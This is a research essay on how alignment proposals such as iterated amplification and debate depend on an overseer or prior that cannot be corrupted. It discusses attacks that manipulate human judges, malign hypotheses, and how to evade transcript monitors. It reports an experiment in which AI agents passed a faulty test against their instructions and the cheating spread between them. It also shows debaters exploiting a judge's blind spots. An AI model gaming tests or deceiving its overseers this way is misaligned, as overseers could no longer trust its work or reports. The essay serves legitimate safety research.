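# Which alignment proposals assume an uncorruptible human source

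## What does it mean for a human source or a prior to be corrupted?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who use them want. In most proposals, the system learns what people want from a person who demonstrates a task, judges an answer, labels an example or gives advice. Some also depend on a prior, meaning the weights that a learning system gives to the possible explanations of the world before it has any data. The term "source" means the human, group of humans or prior whose outputs a proposal treats as its standard of good behaviour or truth.

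A system that learns perfectly from an unsound source will itself be unsound. The most serious case is corruption, a change or defect that makes the source's outputs serve an aim opposed to the user's, or stop matching what the source would endorse on reflection. A referee who takes a bribe is corrupt in this sense, and so is an honest referee whom a player has learned to fool. Corruption often results from "adversarial optimisation", a process in a person, a machine or a hypothesis that selects outputs because they serve an aim opposed to the user's.

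### What five families of proposals take from their source

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out iterated amplification. A human expert splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The human source demonstrates how to split questions and combine answers. There is no external measure of a good answer, so the goal is only implicit in how the human coordinates the copies.

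*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents argue over a question in a zero-sum game, and that a human judge then gives a verdict on which of them provided the most true and useful information.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model may internally represent facts the camera misses, such as that a thief has tampered with it, and the aim is to train a "reporter" that answers questions about those facts. The human source supplies labels, which are answers to questions easy enough for the humans to be confident.

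Jessica Taylor developed quantilization at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a "base distribution" by how useful it expects them to be, then picks at random from the top few per cent. The source here is the base distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it.

The learning-theoretic proposals aim for mathematical guarantees for agents that learn. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, which MIRI's *New paper* (2019) summarises, an agent that learns from rewards can hand a decision to an external advisor. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, assumes fairly little about the advisor, who must avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one. The agent also starts from a prior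 over possible environments, so this family has two sources, the advisor's advice and the prior.

### Five kinds of failure

Sources fail in different ways, and a remedy for one kind of failure can be useless against another. A pharmacy can illustrate the differences.

Some errors are random, as when a tired pharmacist reads 10 mg as 100 mg. The slip is unrelated to the particular prescription, and a colleague who checks it will probably not make the same one. If each of them slips independently on one prescription in a hundred, both slip on one in ten thousand. Even malice can be random in this sense. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a person who is cooperative except on one day in every million, when they have an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed. Christiano thinks this problem is probably soluble, because a large ensemble of such people is very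 unlikely to contain more than one bad member at a time.

*Systematic error.* Suppose every pharmacist in town learned from a textbook that gives the wrong dose for one drug. A second opinion would repeat the mistake. Human judges make many errors of this type. Irving and colleagues point to belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by its logic. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) treats the biases of human evaluators as a cause of systematic error in AI supervision. Whole professions can share such an error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence.

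An attack from outside can corrupt a human source. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that causes an agent to stop behaving cooperatively, and gives the example of a clever argument that convinces a person to sabotage a joint project. The same argument would convince ten copies of that person. Similarly, a forger can submit prescriptions until a pharmacy accepts one style of forgery, then use that style at every branch whose staff had the same training. Irving and colleagues consider the possibility that the attacker is a strong misaligned AI that talks a judge into something dangerous through a text channel alone.

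*A harmful pattern can arise inside the group* without an outside attack or any ill intent, because the group selects for habits that spread well. Suppose one pharmacist skips a tedious check and so serves customers faster. New staff copy whoever is fastest, and within a year nobody does the check. Christiano describes the same danger for a large collaboration of copies, where the group applies selection pressure to the patterns that travel through it, and some of these could come to pursue goals of their own. Harm can also come from combining steps that each look innocent. If one member answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behaviour is best according to those values?", together they amount to an optimiser that no longer defers to the user.

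*A malign hypothesis in the prior.* A learning system that weighs hypotheses by their past success can be misled if one of them is an agent that predicts well until a wrong prediction serves its ends. Suppose the pharmacy orders its stock according to whichever forecasting service has the best record. One service predicts demand perfectly for a year, then gives a false figure that benefits a rival in the week of the largest order. Whether realistic priors give such hypotheses serious weight is disputed, but the failure could occur even if the human who advises the system were entirely sound.

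Two features distinguish attacks, internal patterns and malign hypotheses from ordinary error. The first is that they tend to occur where they do the most damage or are least likely to be noticed. A prescription for cough syrup is as easy to misread as one for morphine, but a forger asks for morphine. Similarly, the false forecast comes with the largest order, and bad habits last where no inspector notices them. The average error rate is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

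The second feature is that adding more copies of the same source does not average the failure away. A forgery that fools one clerk fools the next, a bad habit has more people to spread to in a larger staff, and a second learner with the same prior and data trusts the same false forecaster. FAR.AI (2023) warns in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that copies could even spread the failure. If a model answers a large question by consulting copies of itself, an adversarial answer at one point could "infect" the rest of the tree of questions.

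Systematic error doesn't fit neatly into either group. It also survives copying, as the textbook shows, but nobody placed it to do the most harm, and the textbook's error may concern a drug that doctors rarely prescribe. This offers no protection once something searches for the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI research agents for human approval concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In their argument, this happens without the agents plotting anything, because training rewards whatever reviewers approve and doesn't penalize a flaw that they reliably miss.

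### One case in a million

Is a source safe to learn from if it is sound except on one case in a million, where its output serves an adversary? Assume the bad cases are fixed, so the source fails every time it is given one of them. What counts as a case depends on the family of proposals. It may be a question for the human in amplification, a transcript for a debate judge, a scene to label, an action in a base distribution, or a situation in which an agent asks for advice. For a prior, one in a million is the weight given to a malign hypothesis.

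If the cases come up at random, it looks very safe. A user who draws a thousand cases has a chance of about 0.1 per cent of meeting a bad one, and a user who draws a million has a chance of about 63 per cent. Should each bad case cost a million pounds, the average loss is one pound per case, and an insurer would happily take that on. (It is less safe when a single failure cannot be undone, since then the average is cold comfort.)

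If something searches for the cases, this calculation no longer applies. The usual measure of a search is the bit of selection. One bit is the selection needed to pick out half of the possibilities, two bits pick out a quarter, and *n* bits pick out one part in 2ⁿ. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, one case in a million corresponds to about 20 bits:

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9

Christiano uses a more general version of this measure. Let μ(Q) be the probability that a person who picks questions at random, by any strategy that is not actively evil, comes up with the question Q. The complexity of Q is −log μ(Q). If another process picks questions with probabilities η(Q), its complexity is the maximum of log(η(Q)/μ(Q)) over all questions, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of random draws from μ needed to get one draw from η. An adversary who draws only from the bad millionth makes each bad question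 a million times more likely, so the adversary's process has a complexity of 20 bits. Christiano does not regard this as the final definition, but it is good enough for the arithmetic.

Twenty bits is not much. The number measures how rare the target is, and the effort needed to find it depends on what the searcher can observe. A blind searcher, who learns only whether each attempt worked, needs about a million attempts. A searcher who could always tell which half of the remaining possibilities held the target would need about twenty. Real searches fall between the two. Christiano estimates that one person writing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year. Ten people working blind would therefore produce two million and hit our one-in-a-million case about twice a year. Christiano also suspects that a little selection pressure would turn up attacks ten to a thousand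 times more often than random sampling. At the upper end of that range, one person would need about a thousand attempts, or roughly a day's work. A program that tests a thousand candidates a second could finish even the blind search in about 17 minutes.

In the same essay, Christiano says he would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries (about 27 bits) contain no attack on a well-briefed overseer, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). These are one researcher's intuitions, not measurements. If they are right, our example is a good deal weaker than a careful human, though only by about seven bits at the lower figure.

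There is better evidence about machines. FAR.AI reports that researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Training the opponent took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Someone who had played KataGo only in ordinary games would have had no reason to suspect such a weakness. It is unclear how far this result applies to people. FAR.AI acknowledges that humans may have similar weaknesses that are harder to find, because experiments on humans are expensive and researchers still understand little of how the brain works.

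The search can also happen unplanned, as a side effect of training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) distinguishes the natural distribution of questions, such as those people normally receive, from the induced distribution, which is the questions that reach the human once the AI debaters have learned to play well. A judge who is wrong on only one natural question in a million could still be wrong on most induced questions, because trained debaters could steer toward the questions the judge gets wrong.

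How likely this is depends on the training. FAR.AI asks of each alignment method whether the main AI system has the ability and the incentive to exploit the helper model that supervises it. It subjectively rates the incentive as high where training maximises the helper's score, as in debate and in training on a learned model of human preferences. It rates the incentive as low where the system only imitates examples, because imitation training rewards matching the data and does not reward finding the helper's weak points.

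Adding more sources helps only to the extent that their failures are unrelated. Suppose three judges decide by majority. If each fails at random on one occasion in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three occasions in a trillion. If the three are copies with the same fixed weak point, the majority fails on one case in a million, and the adversary still needs only 20 bits. If two different people with unrelated weak points must both agree before anything happens, the adversary needs about 40. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises the same issue for whole alignment techniques. Researchers increasingly combine several techniques because no single one guarantees safety, and the value of the combination depends on whether the techniques fail independently or together.

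### Excluded, bounded, ignored

A proposal can treat corruption of its source in three ways, and each label needs its own kind of evidence in the text.

Corruption is *excluded* when the text names it and sets it aside, either in a sentence that limits the scope or through an explicit assumption that the source does not fail in the way described. In the report on latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues state that they "won't worry too much about the human making mistakes" that would favour the wrong kind of reporter, and refer the reader to an appendix. Research has to start somewhere, so such an exclusion is not a flaw, but the results hold only where the assumption does.

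Corruption is *bounded* when the text gives a quantity or mechanism that limits it or the harm it can do. The evidence is a theorem, an inequality or a described procedure, together with the conditions under which it works. For example, the *Dodging systematic human errors* post models the human as an oracle that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, and looks for a debate protocol that stays safe under that condition. A larger ε or the wrong μ would break the guarantee. A mechanism without a number also counts, although it is weaker evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest limiting debaters to short statements, so that manipulating the judge would take many statements and give the opponent time to expose the attempt. Nobody has calculated how much protection this gives.

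Corruption is *ignored* when the text does not mention it. This is the hardest of the three to establish, because authors write about the problem under several names, including bias, manipulation, robustness and security, and may discuss it in a different text. For instance, Christiano discusses attacks on the human in an essay separate from the 2018 paper on amplification, and a fair classification has to consider both. A paragraph about noisy labels does not count as discussing attacks, because noise is the only failure that repeated labeling can fix.

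For this reason, each label applies to a kind of failure rather than a whole proposal, and one theorem can get two labels. Kosoy proves a limit on how much a delegating agent loses while it learns, and allows for "corrupt" states in which the advisor and the reward signal both become unreliable. But the proof assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe, which Kosoy calls unrealistic for humans in the real world. The theorem therefore bounds the loss from the agent's own missteps but excludes the case where the advisor leads it into disaster.

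## What does iterated amplification assume about its human?

Iterated amplification repeats one person's judgement, possibly millions of times, to produce a single answer. A rare weakness in that person therefore has many chances to affect the answer. Paul Christiano, who devised the scheme, saw this early and proposed one fix for people who fail at random and another for people whom a clever message can manipulate.

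### From one human to a tree of copies

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit. The choice involves too much for one person to weigh at once, so the person splits it into subquestions: which design serves more people, what each will cost, and what could go wrong. Copies of an AI model answer these, and the person combines the answers into a verdict. This procedure is called amplification. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes it as Amp(M), where M is the model the human can use when answering a question.

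Amplification is slow because each answer requires a human and several calls to the model. Distillation removes this delay by training M to reproduce the output of Amp(M) without splitting the question. The cycle then repeats with the improved M.

At first M answers at random, so the human can only answer questions that need no help, and M learns to copy those answers. Once M can answer simple questions, the human can use its answers to handle slightly harder ones, which M learns next. Christiano and colleagues also train another model to imitate how the human chooses subquestions and combines answers. This saves a lot of human time, but it means that most of the training data comes from an imitation of the human.

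If every imitation were perfect, M would answer like the human alone after one round, like a human with a team of copies after two, and like a human whose assistants have assistants after three. Christiano calls the tree that this sequence approaches HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that is recursive like the tree. Each copy of the human receives one question, can ask further copies subquestions, and sees only the answers they return.

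Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned them almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. A hand-written program stood in for the human in every puzzle, so the experiments are evidence that the training loop is stable, but they don't test how well a person's judgement would remain reliable over repeated rounds.

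In discussing real tasks, the iterated amplification paper assumes that training directs each copy only at the problem it receives. It counts this as an advantage over human organisations, because nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences" among the copies. The discussion does not cover a copy that starts working for somebody else, a possibility Christiano takes up in separate essays.

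### Copies that fail at random

If each human in the tree asks 16 subquestions, the fifth level down has 16⁵ = 1,048,576 copies of that human. If each copy fails at random once in a million times, the chance that at least one copy at that level fails is about 65 per cent. One bad answer need not spoil the result, since the copy above may notice that it conflicts with the other fifteen. But if the copy fails through malice rather than by mistake, it will choose an answer that looks right.

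Christiano calls the remedy reliability amplification. It replaces each copy with a committee of three. The members talk for a while, each proposes an answer, and all of them vote for every proposal they approve of. The committee adopts the proposal with the most votes and breaks ties at random. In the best case, two sound members always outvote a bad one, so the committee fails only when at least two members fail together. With a failure rate ε for each member, that probability is

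3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε² = 3 × 10⁻¹² for ε = 10⁻⁶

Putting such a committee in each of the million places on the bottom level reduces the chance of any failure there from 65 per cent to about three in a million.

Christiano thinks a committee is generally more likely to reduce the failure rate by some constant factor than to square it. Most questions worth asking have many acceptable answers, so two sound members may propose different things and must be able to recognise each other's proposals as good. If they can't, the committee has to choose at random. A single bad member turns up with probability of about 3ε and wins a random choice one time in three, so the failure rate returns to ε, the same as for one member alone. In Christiano's extreme example, nobody can tell 99 good answers from one bad one, so no committee can get the failure rate below 1 per cent. The members also need roughly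 equal abilities, because a bad member who is much cleverer than the other two can tip the choice between their proposals.

Whether a constant factor is enough depends on how much reliability amplification loses. A decision that combines ten others, each with a 1 per cent chance of being bad, has a nearly 10 per cent chance of including a bad one, and repeated amplification compounds this risk. Christiano needs the committees to restore more reliability than amplification loses, without giving up all the ability it adds. He calls this plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

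More recent work on combining AI models also depends on a sound majority. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Adam Kalai, allows an adversary to control some of the models, but fewer than half. The safety guarantee depends on how much the good models overlap in the outputs to which they assign high probability. Kalai offers no method for obtaining the good models.

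### Messages that turn every copy

A committee of three identical people gives no protection against an attack, since a message that corrupts one member corrupts all three. Voting also makes errors slightly more likely on questions that each member usually gets wrong. If each member independently gets a question wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority gets it wrong about 65 per cent of the time.

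Now suppose that particular questions, one in a million, always cause the failure. If the million questions at the bottom of the tree were drawn at random, the chance of meeting a bad one would again be about 65 per cent, and tripling the copies would not change that. But the questions are not random, because whoever writes the top question influences every question below it, and a copy that has already been corrupted can write a bad question and send it to sixteen others.

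Security amplification is Christiano's proposal for building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. It relies on a guess about complexity: attacks on a careful person are complicated, while the questions that a group really needs to ask its members can be simple. Recall that the complexity of a question Q, in bits, is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random comes up with Q. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k⁰ be the complexity below which the group cannot break questions down any further. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is larger than k⁰. If so, the group can break any dangerous question into pieces simpler than kᴬ, and by definition none of those pieces is an attack. Christiano then wants to repeat the process with a group made of such groups, so that each round multiplies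 the difficulty of an attack.

This works only if subquestions really are simpler than the questions they come from. To argue that they are, Christiano builds subquestions into the definition of μ. Half of the time, the imagined person first makes up a random question and then picks one of the N subquestions that would arise in answering it. A subquestion Q′ can arise from many parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and each of them adds to its probability:

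μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

With N = 16, the division by 2N = 32 adds 5 bits to the complexity, and the subquestion needs many possible parents to offset them. "When did it happen?" could arise from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Suppose a question has a complexity of 45 bits and the subquestion could equally well have come from any of 1,024 such questions. The many possible parents subtract 10 bits and the division adds 5, so the subquestion's complexity is at most 40 bits. With 32 possible parents the limit would be 45 bits, and with only one it would be 50. In general, complexity is guaranteed to fall only if someone who sees just the subquestion has less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent, so each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

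For the one-in-a-million source, all the bad questions together have a probability of one in a million, so any single question more probable than that must be safe. Such questions have a complexity below about 20 bits, and there are fewer than a million of them because probabilities add up to one. If a group could do all its work with these questions, its members would never be asked a bad one.

If each level of a tree removes 5 bits from a question, five levels can reduce a 45-bit question to 20 bits. Reducing a 100-bit question to 20 bits would take 16 levels, with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ copies on the bottom one. The 5 bits per level are an illustration, and real questions might simplify faster or not at all. Distillation avoids running a tree of that size, but the trained model then has to match the tree on questions that nobody can check.

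A careful human may be much harder to attack than this source, but testing can confirm only part of that. Ten people testing two million random queries a year between them could rule out most attacks simpler than about 21 bits. They would need 50 years to test the 100 million queries (27 bits) that Christiano feels fairly safe about, though he notes that one sitting can generate many candidates at once. He feels unsafe at 10³⁰ queries, which is far more than any programme could test, and he doesn't know where between these two figures the first attacks would appear.

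The computer scientist Wei Dai doubts that testing can secure the system at all, because a cleverer adversary will find kinds of weakness that the testers could not. There may also be catastrophic failures that a human judge cannot recognise, so testers could not learn to look for them. Christiano replies that he wants protection only against adversaries no smarter than the best AI the defenders could run on their own computers, and that he aims to make bad inputs harder to find with each round. He concedes that no number of rounds will remove weaknesses that come from the training process. Those include hypotheses that are themselves agents, which could enter during distillation even if the human were perfectly sound.

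### Reading a message without seeing it

In ordinary HCH, the human at the top reads the whole question. If that question is an attack, it succeeds before anyone has split it into harmless parts. Security amplification therefore needs a way to answer a question without any member of the group reading all of it, and Christiano's candidate is meta-execution.

Christiano explains it with an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a copy of the agent receives something like "a sentence with this list of words" in place of a sentence containing the phrase. Each word in the list is a pointer to another copy that has seen that word and can answer questions about it. By asking questions, the first copy can work out that the sentence makes a negative assertion about someone and concerns a game, without any copy receiving the whole phrase. A copy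 could still write out the phrase by accident, so Christiano suggests that copies vary their wording at random. An attacker then has to engineer a situation in which the group is likely to produce the phrase by itself.

Arguments are harder to handle this way, because somebody eventually has to judge them. A copy might check whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b without being swayed by the whole argument. But Christiano admits that some argument might persuade people at every level: when they read it, when they examine an outline of their own reasoning about it, when they examine an outline of that examination, and so on. If such an argument exists, attacking the group is no harder than finding the argument, however many rounds are added. Christiano could not think of a plausible example, and was not sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should be called wrong.

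Meta-execution would be easy to try with people, and Christiano spent a summer experimenting with it in a programming project, which made him more optimistic. But he later added a note to his essay that meta-execution clearly cannot work on its own, though he still finds the basic approach plausible. So there is still no procedure that achieves the conjectured bound.

The approach also loses skills that cannot be broken into smaller tasks. In an example that Christiano credits to Wei Dai, a translator has learned French from thousands of sentences and can use that knowledge only by reading a sentence whole. A group in which nobody reads a whole sentence translates badly, and after enough rounds it may know no French and be able to recommend only that the user consult a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer perhaps the billion most common queries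 and nothing else. Even that estimate may be too high, because the billionth most common query has a probability of at most one in a billion. Its complexity is therefore at least 30 bits, more than the 27 bits with which Christiano is comfortable.

Christiano treats it as an open question whether a large enough group of such limited people can still reason about everything that matters. He calls a group that can do this universal. He accepts that the group will lack knowledge that individual people have, but hopes it can learn to use outside sources, including human experts, while weighing the risk of trusting them. If a large enough group is universal, a giant table of human replies to simple questions would in principle be enough to produce arbitrarily sophisticated thought. Christiano estimates that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it uses a small core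 of reasoning that people understand. Otherwise, it would use a messy core learned from humans.

In 2018, William Saunders examined how this restriction would work in practice. Low-bandwidth oversight limits the size of every message that a copy of the human can receive, so a copy that receives a harmful message cannot pass all of it on. Saunders reports Christiano's view that the longest input that could be guaranteed safe is about six common English words. A vocabulary of 1,000 common words allows 10¹⁸ strings of that length, or about 60 bits, though most are nonsense. Wei Dai objects that a person working in such small pieces is in effect writing a program, and that programmers make mistakes. Even an overseer immune to persuasion could split a task incorrectly.

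In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that he sees no single consistent way to fill in the details that makes the whole scheme work, and that solving one difficulty tends to worsen another. Message size fits this complaint, because long messages let attacks through, but shortening them may remove the understanding that made a human worth consulting. Nobody has shown that any length avoids both problems.

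### Harmful patterns inside the tree

The danger can come from the question, but it can also start inside the tree, where copies write messages to one another and some kinds of message may spread better than others. Christiano expects that security and reliability amplification, which can operate on groups as well as individuals, would probably deal with these patterns, but he says the tools for analysing them are missing.

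In a 2019 essay, Christiano suggested having further copies read the transcripts of the tree's work and look for signs that part of it has been corrupted. This roughly doubles the work. It also requires the readers to understand at least as much as the corrupted part does, so Christiano links the problem to universality. The Alignment Newsletter describes a universal agent as one that "knows everything that any other agent could know". Christiano's precise definition requires only that the system be better informed than any simpler computation. If the tree meets that standard for every process inside it, a process that plans to trick the tree should not expect to succeed, because the tree knows whatever the plan relies on. Again, there is no proof that a tree of humans can meet the standard.

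David Udell, writing as a doctoral student in philosophy, tried to describe what a harmful question would look like. It might contain an ideological argument, since books have persuaded many people to abandon their old goals. Udell thinks that a well-chosen and forewarned researcher could resist such arguments. He worries more about threats. For example, a copy might run a theorem prover and receive a valid proof that someone will simulate and torture many copies of the researcher unless the researcher obeys. He worries most about blind searches over all possible strings, because people have met only a tiny fraction of possible messages and nothing guarantees that the rest are harmless. Udell recommends limits on message size, transcript readers, and a rulebook that forbids such searches and tells copies to decline political and decision-theoretic questions. He considers the problem tractable,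 but expects the resulting system to be slower and to refuse some questions.

Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, disputes several of these steps. A 280-character message limit can fail even though nobody changes their values over one tweet, because the first message only has to make the reader ask another question, and the answers can then change the reader's values. Rulebooks can also fail. A copy may face a situation that gives it a stronger reason to break the rules than any that came up in training, and the training data then contain nothing about what it should do.

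Collman also denies that good intentions in the original person carry over to HCH. How a person behaves in an office is weak evidence of what they would do with a trillion dollars, and HCH gives its human comparable resources for thinking. In one of his examples, a person knows that answering "42" will save the world and any other answer will doom it. Asked for the capital of France, this person answers "42", and so does a faithful HCH. The user gets a false answer even though no attack has occurred and the person's values are intact. Udell replies that he wants a first research assistant to be meeker and simply work on whatever task it gets. Collman answers that imitating a human does not produce such an assistant, since a good human would sometimes refuse the task.

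Wei Dai asked about enemies outside the system. A rival with its own AI could run the search that Udell's rulebook forbids and find a message that looks innocent but makes some part of the tree generate a harmful question. Udell conceded that he had pictured a world without AI-assisted adversaries who could reach HCH. This matters a good deal for security amplification, which is meant to survive a deliberate search. Wei Dai also pointed out that refusing political questions gives up HCH's help with moral and social progress. Udell accepted this too and would leave politics to a later, better system.

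Charlie Steiner thinks we should look for attractors in HCH rather than for a single deadly message. An attractor, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems, is a set of states that a process tends to enter and then not leave. In HCH, it is a kind of message that leads its reader to write another of the same kind, as sad text might prompt more sad text. If a message strays a little from the pattern of a strong attractor, the reader's natural reaction brings it back. A sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes the viewer into copying it exactly is therefore a weak attractor, since one wrong flash would break it. Steiner expects strong attractors to resemble ordinary human nature in an exaggerated form, such as a habitual way of framing the problem, an exciting apparent solution, or a joke too good not to share.

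The mathematics is fairly clear for questions, because the first question each copy sends down depends only on the one it received. Answers are harder to analyse, since each depends on both the original question and the answers from below. Steiner is unsure how common attractors are among answers, and he does not claim they would be malicious. He worries that a deep tree would drift away from good reasoning and toward whatever spreads well among copies of one person. If that person is stuck in an unproductive way of thinking about a philosophical question, every copy starts out stuck in the same way.

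One reply to Steiner is that human research already works like this. People pass their thoughts and habits on to their future selves and to colleagues, so if good researchers can solve a problem, a faithful imitation of them should solve it too. Steiner partly agrees, but answers that HCH is a "monoculture" of one psychology and must pass on everything it learns through short messages, whereas a person keeps their memories from one day to the next. Building the tree from several different people would weaken the first objection, and allowing longer messages would weaken the second but would also let larger attacks through.

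### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Nobody has run HCH with human copies, but groups of identical AI models are easy to study. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Most of them used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code written to fool the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent was counted as cheating if its program passed the faulty test.

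When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared file of their teammates' programs, in which an automatic check had marked each program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copying, every cheater wrote original code. The agents had picked up the idea of cheating, which survives rewording, as Steiner would expect of a strong attractor.

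To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. In every network, one agent was planted to always cheat and 64 to always be honest. None of the code was labelled "accepted". The share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so they had not become permanent cheats.

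The results on defences bear on Christiano's transcript readers. An AI reviewer read each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, and 34 per cent of the agents who then saw one cheated. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread, and deletion is the step that matters most for any scheme that cuts bad branches out of a tree. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the check had accepted.

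HCH is probably safer than these teams because its copies share no file, cannot see their neighbours' work, and each start fresh with one question. The experiment closest to HCH tested whether cheating carries over to a new problem. When the same agent continued in one conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again on the second, against 32 per cent of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. This is modest evidence that limiting what passes between agents helps. Which model served as the source mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

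The agents were language models, and cheating was the only way to pass this task, so the results are weak evidence about whether copies of a thoughtful researcher would corrupt one another. They are more relevant to amplification as engineers would build it, with trained imitations of the human doing most of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues expected the copies not to have conflicting preferences because training directs each one at its assigned problem. The gpt-5.6-luna agents in Vaid's teams all had the same weights and rule, and most of them broke the rule after seeing a teammate get away with breaking it.

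### A bound that still needs a proof

Iterated amplification allows for a corruptible human. It handles random failures with a committee, which works if the members fail independently and can recognise good answers, but it relies on a conjecture for attacks and harmful patterns. Christiano lists what a proof would need: (1) a procedure for breaking questions down, (2) a suitable definition of complexity, and arguments that (3) complex questions always yield simpler ones, (4) the simplest questions are safe, and (5) a group of cooperative people is itself cooperative. His essays sketch the first two and give reasons for hope about the third and fourth.

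The last assumption is the least secure, because innocent steps by cooperative members can add up to an optimiser that no longer defers to the user. Christiano says that good sense isn't enough to avoid this, because the human at the source would also have to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous. He regards that as an unsolved theoretical problem.

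## What does debate assume about its judge?

Debate's design assumes that AI systems will argue for whatever wins. One debater gains only what the other loses, so the human doesn't need to trust either of them. The design doesn't scrutinize the judge in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the hope as turning hard problems into "easier ones where human judgment can be relied upon". The mathematics of debate treats the judge as an oracle, a function that receives a question and returns an answer, and the main theorems hold only if its answers are right.

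### One wrong verdict is enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and so on until they reach a point that the judge can check. The judge never sees the other arguments the agents could have made, but if both agents choose their best moves, the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the rest. This depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

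To find out how much the game could add to a weak judge, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. H reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. On its own, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If an agent proposes a solution and H checks it, the pair can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. An opponent extends the range again. With alternating moves x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, Alice wins the debate about a question q if

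∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on, until H accepts. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the game's length.

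The proof uses a textbook theorem to turn any PSPACE problem into a formula of this kind with a suitable H, and Irving and colleagues then make that H the judge. This step assumes a sound judge, because they choose the judge to fit the problem and it never makes a mistake. They acknowledge near the end of the paper that their judges are "limited but free of error". So the theorem shows what strong debaters can do for a weak but reliable judge, but not whether any human is such a judge.

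Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, can show how little error it takes to break the result. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range. One of her two counts must be too high, so Bob points to it and they repeat this on that half. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, and H checks whether it is prime, so a perfect judge catches Alice every time.

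Suppose H mistakes one particular number for a prime. The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power, so Alice knows which number it is. She adds her imaginary prime to whichever half contains that number and tells the truth about everything else. After 20 rounds the judge is certain to wrongly rule in her favour, despite being right about 999,999 numbers in a million.

An imperfect judge can still benefit from debate. In the 2018 paper's only formal experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels chosen by the debaters. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The debaters had full access to the judge and could search for pixels that would sway it, so the remaining 11.1 per cent measures how often a dishonest debater could win.

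### When the human is right by definition

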